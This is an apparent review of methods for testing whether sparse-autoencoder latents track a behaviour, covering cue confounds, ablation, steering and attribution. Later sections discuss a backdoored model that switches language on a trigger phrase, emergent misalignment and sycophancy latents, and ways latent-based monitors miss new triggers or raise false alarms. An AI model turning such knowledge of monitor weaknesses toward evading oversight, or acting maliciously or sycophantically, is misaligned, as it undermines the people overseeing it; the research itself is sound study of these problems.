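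None of the 248 latents from the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. None of the 126 latents from the other eight configurations qualified either. One latent fired on text that plans an answer, such as "Initially, I need to examine the steps". It also fired on advice to tourists about reaching some temple ruins, because both use the pattern "to do this, first you need to". Another fired on step-by-step arithmetic and on instructions for ironing a shirt.

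Of the 153 latents for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, three quarters needed at most two. For those latents, at least three in ten attempts of each kind succeeded, which chance errors in a good detector would rarely produce. Three successes in 50 attempts would be weaker evidence, because a latent that wrongly fired in only 5% of attempts would reach three 46% of the time. Gemini wrote these texts to cause errors, so the error rate in ordinary text is probably much lower.

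Some counterexamples also depend on what counts as reasoning. Instructions for crossing a mountain pass involve planning but no deduction, and many people would call planning a kind of reasoning. Some paraphrases lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. One paraphrase of reasoning about medical uses of machine learning just lists those uses, so a latent that does not activate on it may be correct. Having people check whether each text shows the behaviour would resolve many of these cases.

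The ranking also changed with the reasoning dataset. In six layers of two Gemma 3 models, the top-100 lists from the two datasets had 11 to 32 latents in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the lists are related, but most of each is specific to its dataset. Real specialisation may explain part of the difference, because one dataset consists of hard mathematics problems and the other covers general questions. However, the researchers found only confounds even among the shared latents they examined.

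The finding applies to latents that a contrast ranking selects, so a true reasoning latent could exist further down the list, just as the behaviour detector came second in the invented example. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread across many latents, or that some latents may respond to a mixture of cues and reasoning. Their 64-token texts may be too short to show some kinds of reasoning.

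### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect cue detectors. They write the model's activation on a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

Here v₁ is a fixed direction that represents the cue, and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as wording and order of steps. It is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, and b sets its overall size. The autoencoder's dictionary has exactly one latent for each of the k directions, all at right angles. It chooses the latent values z that minimise

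‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where W contains the dictionary's directions. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty.

Because the directions are at right angles, each latent can be solved separately. The solution moves each value towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single large value, so it survives as a − λ/2. The varying part consists of many small values, each of typical size b/√(k − 1). As k grows, almost all of them fall below λ/2 and disappear. The theorem bounds the expected squared size of what remains:

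E‖z₂…z_k‖² ≤ b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue and the variation start with equal squared size on average. The variation keeps 42% of its squared size if it spreads over 4 directions, 8.5% over 25, and 0.24% over 100, while the cue keeps 56% in all three cases. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K largest values. If K stays fixed, the share of the variation these autoencoders can keep also shrinks towards zero as k grows.

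The theorem describes how a finished, ideal dictionary encodes an activation. It doesn't cover training, and real dictionaries have many more latents than dimensions, with directions that overlap. Real variation in reasoning is also unlikely to be evenly spread noise. If planning and backtracking each have their own direction, each could survive as a large value.

The step from the mathematics to cues is the weakest part of the argument. The theorem shows that sparse coding keeps whatever is constant and drops whatever varies, but it doesn't require v₁ to be a word. If a model represented "I am working through a problem" as one constant direction, the theorem would also predict that the autoencoder keeps it. Ma and colleagues assume that the constant part is a cue. They present the theory as motivation for the experiments, and only the experiments can support that assumption.

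### Answerability across five datasets

Token injection changes the cue directly. A researcher can also change the whole dataset while keeping the behaviour the same. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, did this for answerability, meaning whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They searched dictionaries of 131,000 latents from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. They then tested the best latents on four other datasets:

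- **IDK** has questions in the same style as SQuAD's.
- **BoolQ** has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- **Equations** asks for a result such as n × t, where the value of t may be missing.
- **Celebrities** asks for the age of a person who may or may not be famous.

In the later layer, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's activations at that layer, reached about 0.9. Several latents also did well on the equations, and a few did well on IDK and the celebrities, but they did badly on BoolQ. The linear probe also had uneven results and did badly on the celebrities, so this kind of failure is not unique to sparse autoencoders.

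The earlier layer's dictionary contained good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but ranking latents on SQuAD failed to put them at the top. Combining several of the top SQuAD latents improved results on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched with BoolQ instead, the results were often much worse. BoolQ's unanswerable questions come from pairing a question with the wrong passage, which is only one way for a question to be unanswerable, so a latent can score well by detecting the mismatch.

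Answerability also may not be a single behaviour inside the model. Detecting an undefined variable in an equation may have little in common with failing to recognise a name. If so, we should expect different latents for different datasets, and it would be a mistake to call any one of them "the answerability feature".

### Failures that have nothing to do with a spurious cue

A latent can fail on new data even if it detects the right concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers built from latents with ordinary classifiers built from the model's activations, using 113 datasets. Eight of these also had test data that differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language. On that data, the latent-based classifiers often lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones.

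Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether spurious latents caused the large losses on three tasks. For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest difference between the classes and had a language model describe them. A second model ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to put spurious ones last. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the original losses, so spurious latents were probably not the main cause.

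The clearest example is the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The most relevant latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was reasonable, but when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and didn't fire on the French one at all. Because the latent covers only part of the concept, removing other latents can't fix the poor performance on French. The classifier also needs latents that respond to the phrase in other languages.

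They also found latents that do detect a cue in the dataset. One separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the classifiers used only the activation on the last token. An ordinary classifier had learned the same cue. Counting the final characters in each class would have revealed this cue before ranking the latents.

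In another case, the labels were the problem. A latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled for grammar, but many of its apparent false alarms looked ungrammatical to the researchers. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On sentences with disputed labels, the latent agreed with the majority vote more often than either of two classifiers trained on the original labels did.

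Overall, the latent agreed with the majority vote about as often as the classifiers did, so it must have made more mistakes on the undisputed sentences. But a mediocre purity score can come from bad labels, so a researcher should read some of a unit's false alarms before rejecting it.

### Complete answers and good reasoning

Labels can also follow a property closely tied to the behaviour. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) wanted latents that distinguish good reasoning from bad. They took responses from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model's answers receive a numerical reward, and labelled 1,000 high-reward responses as good and 1,000 low-reward ones as bad. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

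They measured separation with the *silhouette*, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.005 using all latents, and 0.79 after they selected the latents that best separated the groups and projected the result onto a map. They point out that the increase comes partly from the selection, because they chose latents that separated the same responses they then measured. A dictionary trained on ordinary text showed almost no separation, even after the same kind of selection.

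The good and bad responses also differed in obvious ways:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 1,211 | 453 |
| Puts a final answer in a box | 99% | 69% |
| Finishes its reasoning section | 100% | 83% |

A classifier that used only these three properties had an AUROC of 0.70, although the spread between test runs was 0.20. A classifier that used word frequencies, with no access to the model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out texts and 0.83 in cross-validation. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly separate complete answers from incomplete ones.

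The results support the slightly weaker conclusion that separating these two sets is poor evidence of a reasoning latent, since the word classifier can separate them too. Removing the words for boxed answers and similar cues from the texts lowered the classifier's AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.83. It must have used other differences in wording, and some of those could reflect the quality of the reasoning.

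A direct test would be to repeat the ranking on complete responses only. Given the percentages in the table, at least 520 bad responses must both contain a boxed answer and finish their reasoning, so there is enough data. A latent that still separated good from bad among these responses, after matching for length, would be a much better candidate.

### Untrained networks as a control

A researcher can also repeat the ranking on a copy of the network with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about reasoning or refusal, but it still produces different activations for different tokens, so an autoencoder trained on it can contain latents that detect words. If the best latent in the random network scores as high as the best one in the trained network, a high score on the contrast set doesn't require anything the model learned. In the invented example, a latent for "wait" could score 0.96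 in both networks.

High interpretability scores don't rule this out, since Gerasimov and colleagues found latents with high detection scores in a GPT-2 with random weights. A stricter version of the control keeps the trained token embeddings (the first representation of each token) and randomises only the later layers.

The random-network control is better at revealing a weak contrast set than at confirming that a latent follows the behaviour. A trained network also represents phrases, formats and styles that a random one doesn't, so a latent for textbook prose could easily score higher than every latent in the random network without responding to reasoning.

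### When following the dataset is acceptable

A cue can be part of the behaviour. People and models often express a change of plan with words like "wait", and Ma and colleagues stress that they don't regard wording and reasoning as opposites. The cue may also help the model predict the text that follows. If someone inserts "wait, let me reconsider" into a web page, it is reasonable to expect a correction next, and a latent that represents this expectation should fire.

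Whether a cue detector is good enough depends on its use. Someone who wants to count refusals in past logs can use a latent that detects "I cannot help with that" if the model nearly always refuses in those words. The same latent is a poor choice for monitoring a model whose style may change, and it is little help in explaining how the model decides to refuse.

Similarly, a latent that works only in one field is enough for someone who works only in that field. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that researchers should train narrow dictionaries, because a general dictionary has a limited number of latents and uses most of them for common patterns. They cite Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million latents, although the model could list every borough. If a dictionary has no latent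 for a concept, the top latent in any ranking for that concept will track a cue or a neighbouring concept.

O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using two sizes of Gemma 2. The dictionaries explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance in the model's activations than general GemmaScope dictionaries of the same size. They also report that automated and human evaluations found latents for clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

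Some of this advantage is expected, because the narrow dictionaries were trained on medical text. About 94% of that text comes from one collection of entrance-exam questions, so a latent that seems to detect a disease might instead respond to the way exams describe it. Anyone who wanted to use the latent on doctors' notes would need to test it there first.

### Backtracking without the usual words

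Training a dictionary on activations averaged over a span of text, as Wang and colleagues do with their chunk-level autoencoders, may also produce latents that depend less on cues. One token in a 128-token span contributes less than 1% of the average, so a latent is less likely to depend on it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on five reasoning relations, including backtracking, using the latent they had chosen for each relation in each dictionary. A language model had written passages showing each relation, with instructions that no cue word should predict the relation perfectly. For each of 100 held-out passages per relation, it then wrote two new ones:

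- The **cue-free** passage keeps the relation but removes the usual words. A traveller who finds the road blocked, returns and takes another is backtracking, even if nobody says "wait".
- The **cue-only** passage keeps the words but removes the relation, as in a request to wait by the entrance.

The latent from the Mean-Chunk dictionary, which reconstructs the average of each span, fired on 66% of the 100 cue-free backtracking passages (95% interval about 56% to 75%). The latents from BatchTopK and Temporal, two dictionaries trained on single tokens, each fired on less than 5%. Temporal had the highest recall for reasoning on the original passages, so a ranking based on those passages alone would have favoured a dictionary whose latent rarely fired without cues.

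The test was harder in one respect for the token-level dictionaries, because the cue-free passages leave out words that had activated their latents and the cue-only passages include such words. The rewriting didn't target any cues that the chunk-level latents may depend on. Wang and colleagues accurately describe the comparison as a stress test built around the baselines' words. A fairer version would find and remove each latent's own cues.

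The summary measure averages the share of cue-free passages that a latent fires on and the share of cue-only passages that it does not fire on. A latent that never fires scores 50%, as does one that fires at random. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, so both did worse than chance on these passages, which were designed to cause errors. Three versions of another chunk-level design scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is better than chance but still includes many errors.

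### A test procedure

The first step is to list the likely cues. A researcher can read the tokens that most activate the top units and compare the two sets for length, format and final characters. Training a simple word-frequency classifier on the texts also helps. If the classifier separates the sets well, its most heavily weighted words are candidate cues.

The next step is to cross the most likely cue with the behaviour. This requires four equal groups of texts: with both, with only the behaviour, with only the cue, and with neither. These are the firing rates we would expect from four invented units:

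| What the unit responds to | Both | Behaviour only | Cue only | Neither | Purity × specificity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cue | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The behaviour | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Only the two together | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Either one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The third unit has a perfect product although it does not fire on any example that shows the behaviour without the cue. The four firing rates should therefore appear alongside any composite score.

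All four groups should come from the same source. If people wrote the original texts and a language model wrote only the cue-free ones, the model's style becomes a new cue. Someone should also read a sample from each group to check that the behaviour is present or absent as intended.

Crossing handles only the cues that the researcher thought of, so the next step is to paraphrase the texts that activate each unit most, keeping the suspected cue in some paraphrases and removing it from others. If a unit fires on 80% of the originals, 76% of the paraphrases with the cue and 10% of those without it, removing the cue caused the drop. If it fires on only 10% of both kinds of paraphrase, the unit depends on something else in the wording, or the paraphrases have lost the behaviour.

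The researcher should then repeat the ranking on a second dataset that someone else built in a different way. Testing only the top unit from the first dataset isn't enough, because the good answerability latents for other datasets were different ones. If the researcher scores several hundred of the top units on both datasets and ranks each by the lower of its two scores, a unit like the behaviour detector could overtake the cue detectors. The researcher should keep the thresholds from the first dataset, since choosing new ones would hide a drop in performance.

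Using the crossed texts to choose a new top feature is itself a selection, so the researcher should set aside half of the texts in each group for the final score.

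## Testing whether a top feature changes what the model does

A unit's activation can correlate with a behaviour in every dataset even if the unit has no effect on that behaviour. Steering or ablating the unit can show whether it has an effect.

### Why a perfect detector can have no influence

A network computes a lot of information that it doesn't use to produce a given output. Suppose units P and Q both fire on exactly the requests that a model refuses, but later layers use only P to produce the refusals. Removing P stops the refusals and removing Q has no effect, yet both units score 1 on purity, specificity and coverage because these measures depend only on when a unit fires.

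Even if later layers do use a unit, the result of an experiment depends on what else they use:

| What the model needs to produce the behaviour | Removing the unit | Activating the unit on other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Something else entirely | No change | No change |
| Either this unit or another one | No change | The behaviour appears |
| Both this unit and another one | The behaviour stops | No change |
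| This unit alone | The behaviour stops | The behaviour appears |

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for a model's behavior, and steering tests whether it is sufficient to produce that behavior. A researcher who runs only one test can miss a unit that matters.

Before researchers used sparse autoencoders, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that a neuron's class selectivity in image networks was a poor predictor of how much the network depended on it. But average accuracy can hide this dependence. If removing a neuron made a network fail on one class out of 1,000, average accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it's better to measure the drop in accuracy on the neuron's preferred class.

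*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) intervened during training instead, by rewarding or penalising class selectivity. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on test accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. Networks can therefore learn to do without selective neurons, but a network trained normally may still use the ones it has.

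### Ablation and its controls

One way to ablate a latent is to set it to zero, reconstruct the model's activations from the remaining latents, and let the model continue from the reconstruction. Errors in the reconstruction can change the output on their own. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from OpenVLA, a model that controls robots and normally completed 68% of its simulated tasks. With no latents removed, replacing its activations at layer 16 with a reconstruction that explained 99.9% of the variance lowered its completion rate to zero.

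To avoid this problem, they compute the reconstruction with and without the latent and add only the difference to the original activations. For a latent with activation zᵢ and direction dᵢ, this subtracts zᵢdᵢ and leaves the rest unchanged. A simpler precaution is to check that the model still shows the behaviour when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and to discard the experiment if it doesn't.

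Removing random latents gives a baseline for the effect of removing a top-ranked one. The comparison is fairer if the random latents fire about as often and as strongly as the latent under test. Most latents fire rarely or weakly, so removing one at random often changes almost nothing, and a top-ranked latent can look influential just because it is very active.

### Steering, strength and fluency

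To steer with a latent, a researcher adds a multiple of its direction to the model's activations while the model generates text. The main difficulty is choosing the multiple. An influential latent can look inert if the multiple is too small. Khan and colleagues found that 2.7% of latents in one layer of a nine-billion-parameter model needed a larger multiple than any they tested, as did 46% in a later layer. If the multiple is too large, a behaviour can disappear because the model's text has become incoherent. A common solution is to use the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent.

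Steering with random directions controls for the effect of disturbing the model at all, which is why *SAEScientist-Bench* credits a latent only with its gain over such a direction. Every condition in the comparison, including the random one, must disturb the activations by the same amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, pushed Llama-3.1-8B away from three latents at once and found that 21% of its answers to unrelated questions degenerated. Pushing away from one of them with the same multiple caused no degeneration, but the total push was smaller. When they increased the single push to match, 12.5% of answers degenerated, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlapped heavily.

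They also found that common fluency checks miss a lot of damage. Some sets of texts passed checks for very short outputs and repeated words even though their lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) was only about a third of normal. These texts repeated whole phrases. Measuring how probable the text is under the unmodified model also misses this problem, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. A researcher should therefore also measure lexical diversity and read some of the steered text.

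### The "philosophy of mind" latent

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for latents behind the tendency of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to write about consciousness, meaning and reality when asked what fascinates it. The top latent in their ranking, which they labelled "philosophy of mind", affected the model's output. Pushing against its direction reduced the share of answers with this philosophical vocabulary from 93% to 9%. Pushing along it made the vocabulary appear in 53% to 73% of answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres, where it had been absent.

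These pushes also reduced the text's lexical diversity, to 65% of normal under suppression and 39% under amplification. Random directions also reduced diversity to 65% when they disturbed the activations as much as the suppression did, so part of the fall from 93% to 9% may be a general effect of the disturbance. The evidence from Llama is cleaner because amplifying its top latent put that model's characteristic vocabulary into 50% to 80% of unrelated answers without reducing diversity.

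The label that failed belonged to another Qwen latent. It fires on statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they called it "AI self-disclaimer". They then measured how often such disclaimers appeared at five steering strengths:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

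At +500, the model wrote about being deep in contemplation instead of giving disclaimers. If the latent simply produced disclaimers, activating it more strongly should not make them rarer. A researcher who tested only −1000 would have seen the disclaimers disappear and concluded that the label was right.

Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so the contemplative voice was often incoherent. The result was clearer for a similar latent in Gemma-2-2B. Moderate suppression reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and raised the share written as "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as varied as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how many latents behave like this. A screen of Qwen's top 50 found no other coherent example, but Qwen's text becomes repetitive at the steering strengths needed to see one.

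### Attribution as a shortcut

Steering with every latent in a large dictionary would take too long. *Attribution* uses calculus to estimate the effect of removing each latent, without running a separate experiment for each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from a prompt and a response that the model gave to it. The loss L is low when the model considers that response probable. For latent i at token t, the attribution is

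δ = −(g·dᵢ) × ((a − ā)·dᵢ).

Here a is the model's activations at the token, ā is their average over many prompts, dᵢ is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the activations changed slightly. The attribution is large when the latent's direction is unusually active and makes the response more probable.

Suppose the activations measure 5 along the latent's direction, the average is 1, and the gradient of the loss along that direction is −0.2. The attribution is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so returning the activation to its average should raise the loss by about 0.8 and make the response a little less than half as probable.

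To focus on one behaviour, they take two responses to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract one attribution from the other. They average this difference over tokens and prompts. This requires only one gradient per response for all of the roughly 2 million latents.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays about the same between a and ā. If the model gives its response a probability so close to 1 that small changes make no difference, the gradient is close to zero, even if removing the latent completely would change the output. Attribution can also be high for latents that have no effect, so researchers still need to check the highest-scoring ones by steering or ablation.

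### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

The clearest example of detection without control comes from a backdoor study by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers had trained them to change language when they see a trigger phrase. After "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", an English text continues in French, and another phrase triggers German. The switch is harmless, and software can recognise the language automatically.

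They trained autoencoders on the output of a layer's attention component, the output of its MLP component, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its outputs. They ranked latents by F1, based on how well each one distinguished texts that contained the trigger from ordinary translation requests and general training text. The translation requests helped exclude latents that respond to any request for French. They then ablated the best candidates on triggered texts and steered with them on texts without the trigger.

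Here are three of the results for French in the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Where the latents are | Best F1 | Clean texts that switched to French under steering | Triggered texts in French, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1% | No drop |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| Residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | At most 3% | 71% → 77% |

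F1 can't distinguish the attention latents from the residual-stream latents at layer 15, although only the latter controlled the switch. Latents with a low F1 can still affect the output. In one group of experiments on the German trigger, no latent had an F1 above 0.27, yet ablating the selected latents reduced the share of German continuations by as much as 62 percentage points.

Gradient-based attribution was misleading for the layer-31 latents. It marked them as drivers of the switch, but neither steering nor ablation confirmed this. The latents mostly promote common French words, and Antoun and colleagues conclude that they reflect the language the model has already selected.

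The German trigger also shows why both tests are worth running. Ablating the selected latents in one dictionary reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, while steering with trigger latents almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of the training text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because steering with a latent from a dictionary trained without any trigger examples produced German continuations for 93% of clean texts. The trigger latents may work only in combination with something else, as in the third row of the table of possible outcomes.

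### Four rankings for robot policies

For robots, researchers can test influence by counting completed tasks. Jin and colleagues compared four ways to choose latents:

- **Event-aligned:** the activation jumps, drops or spikes at key moments in the arm's movement, such as a grasp or release.
- **Window-mean:** the average activation around those moments is high.
- **Task-mean:** the average activation over the whole task is high.
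- **Random:** the latent fires at least once and isn't among the top choices of the other rankings.

They removed the top latents from each list one at a time and averaged the change in the success rate. They tested OpenVLA and two parts of another model, π0.5, at four layers each. The values are percentage points, and the ranges cover the layers:

| Model part | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
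|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, vision and language | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a latent's activation was a much better guide to its influence than the activation's average strength. Only 5% of the top event-aligned latents also appeared in either ranking by average activation.

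The same comparison on π0.5 gave no useful order. Removing single latents from its vision and language part had little effect, whichever ranking was used to choose them. In its action part, nearly every high-ranked latent was essential. This may partly reflect activation strength, because removing a very active latent changes the model's state more than removing a weak one. Removing random latents with matched activation would show how much of the effect comes from activation strength.

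A large drop in success also doesn't show that a latent controls a particular event. In both OpenVLA and the action part of π0.5, removing latents chosen for one task hurt other tasks almost equally, so many of them probably contribute to movement in general. Some random latents had specific effects that didn't show up in the success rate. When one was amplified, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and still completed every trial. The best latent from the rankings added 7.2 cm on a similar task.

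### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If detection is a poor guide to influence, researchers can add a quick measurement of influence to the ranking. Khan and colleagues choose their 300 latents by firing rate, then steer with each one and sum the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. They discard a latent if the sum is below 0.01, which means that steering shifted less than 0.5% of the probability between tokens.

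*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses two scores to separate the roles of a latent. Both start from the tokens that the latent's direction promotes most. To find these tokens, researchers multiply the direction by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into token scores.

- The **input score** measures how well the promoted tokens match the text on which the latent fires.
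- The **output score** measures how well they match what the model writes when someone steers with the latent.

A latent that fires on the word "Paris" and promotes "Paris" would have a high input score, but its output score would be low if steering with it didn't make the model write about Paris. Arad and colleagues found that latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. The researchers tested only single latents in the Gemma 2 models. The output score could also undervalue a latent that changes something not tied to particular words, such as the length of an answer.

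*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, compared the interpretability and steering scores of 90 autoencoders, which covered three language models, five types of autoencoder and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score was SAEBench's detection accuracy. For steering, a judge rated each text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

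The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, measured by *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs of dictionaries that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The scores therefore agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was stronger in the sparsest dictionaries (0.54) and absent or slightly negative in the two least sparse groups. Each dictionary's scores are averages over 100 latents, so the correlation doesn't measure how well interpretability predicts steering for single latents within a dictionary.

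The researchers then selected latents by their effect on *token confidence*, defined as

C = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ,

where the sum covers the k most likely next tokens. They used k = 1, so C depends only on the probability of the most likely token, and a lower C means a more confident model. They measured C after the neutral words "From my experience," with and without amplifying the latent, and selected latents with the largest change in either direction. If a latent raises the top probability from 0.30 to 0.60, the change is −0.69. If it lowers it to 0.15, the change is +0.69, which counts equally.

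This measure ignores which token is most likely. If the most likely token changed from "I" at 0.30 to "cake" at 0.30, the change in confidence would be zero. Khan and colleagues' total would reflect the switch, and would be 0.6 if "I" fell to zero and "cake" rose from zero.

Selecting latents by the change in confidence improved steering on all three models:

| Steering score, out of 2 | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
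|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper gives the average improvement over the output score as 52.52%. The gains calculated from the averages in the table are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%, so the 52.52% may be an average over individual autoencoders. The researchers also tried several subsets of latents for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best. Selecting the best subset inflates the score, so a random ranking put through the same procedure would be a valuable control. Even the best average is only 0.399 out of 2.

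After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero. But this correlation uses the percentage gain in steering, while the 0.298 uses the steering score. Suppose selection raises one dictionary from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable dictionary has a smaller percentage gain (100% versus 200%) but still steers better. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict a dictionary's percentage gain from selection, but it doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to how well the selected latents steer.

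*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that steering with the latents that had the highest statistical scores was not the best approach. It suggests adding other latents for the same concept that the ranking missed. Latents with directions similar to that of a linear probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well.

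### Two ways to find latents behind misalignment

OpenAI researchers have used both activation differences and attribution to study *emergent misalignment*. This is when training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, selected latents in two steps:

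1. They measured how much each of 2.1 million latents became more active after the bad training, and kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment, limiting incoherent answers to 10%. Steering in the opposite direction with these ten also reduced misalignment in the badly trained models.

The strongest of the ten ranked only tenth by increase in activation. It fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. The others ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd, and many of them respond to sarcasm or fiction. If the researchers had steered with only the top ten latents by activation, they would have found one of these, and with the top 100 they would have found four.

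This method misses influential latents whose activations hardly change, because they never reach the steering step. It also needs two closely related models, one with the behaviour and one without.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the first step with attribution, which selects latents using only the misaligned model. They used 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses from a model trained on inaccurate health information. The top latents promoted words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". They then steered with the top 100 latents by attribution and, for comparison, the top 100 by activation difference. More of the attribution latents changed the amount of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. A second experiment, on a model that wrongly validates users' beliefs, found the same with 148 pairs.

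The latent with the highest attribution in both experiments also had the strongest steering effect of all the latents tested. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It is called the "provocative" feature because the texts that activate it are mostly political arguments, and steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory.

The steering result alone doesn't show that the two behaviours share a cause, because a latent that makes every answer more extreme could raise both scores. The attribution result is better evidence, since it concerns responses the models gave without steering. It would still help to check whether the same latent ranks highest for unrelated behaviours.

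### When detection is enough

Some uses of a latent don't depend on its effect on the model's output. For example, someone who uses a dictionary to find medical texts in a large collection only needs a latent that fires on those texts, so the tests for purity, coverage and surface cues are enough.

Monitoring a model is a harder case because, as Antoun and colleagues point out, a latent that detects a trigger can help an auditor find suspicious behaviour even if editing the latent does nothing. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the score on their misalignment test was still 0%. The latent could therefore serve as an early warning. But it was also their strongest latent for steering, so it isn't an example of a latent that detects a problem without influencing the model.

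A detector that doesn't influence the output can keep firing after the behaviour has gone. If further training removed Gaperon's backdoor, the attention latent might still respond to the trigger phrase, and a monitor based on it would raise false alarms. If someone trained the model to respond to a new trigger phrase, the latent would probably miss it. The layer-31 latents have a different weakness as monitors. They mostly track whether the model is writing French, which a language detector can tell from the output. Influence on the output doesn't guarantee that a latent will remain a good detector either, so anyone using one for monitoring should remeasure its false alarms and misses whenever the model changes.
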